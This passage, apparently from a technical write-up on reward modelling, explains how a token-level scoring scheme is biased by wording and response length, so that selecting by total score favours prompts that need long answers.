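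The main weakness is that the scores depend on wording. If the reward model would begin with "Yes" and the policy begins with "Indeed", the first token gets −1 and no later token can get more than 0, even if the answer is perfect. The totals also depend on length. A 200-token response that needs no correction scores 200, while an equally good 20-token response scores 20. Using these totals to select responses from many prompts would therefore favour prompts that need long answers.
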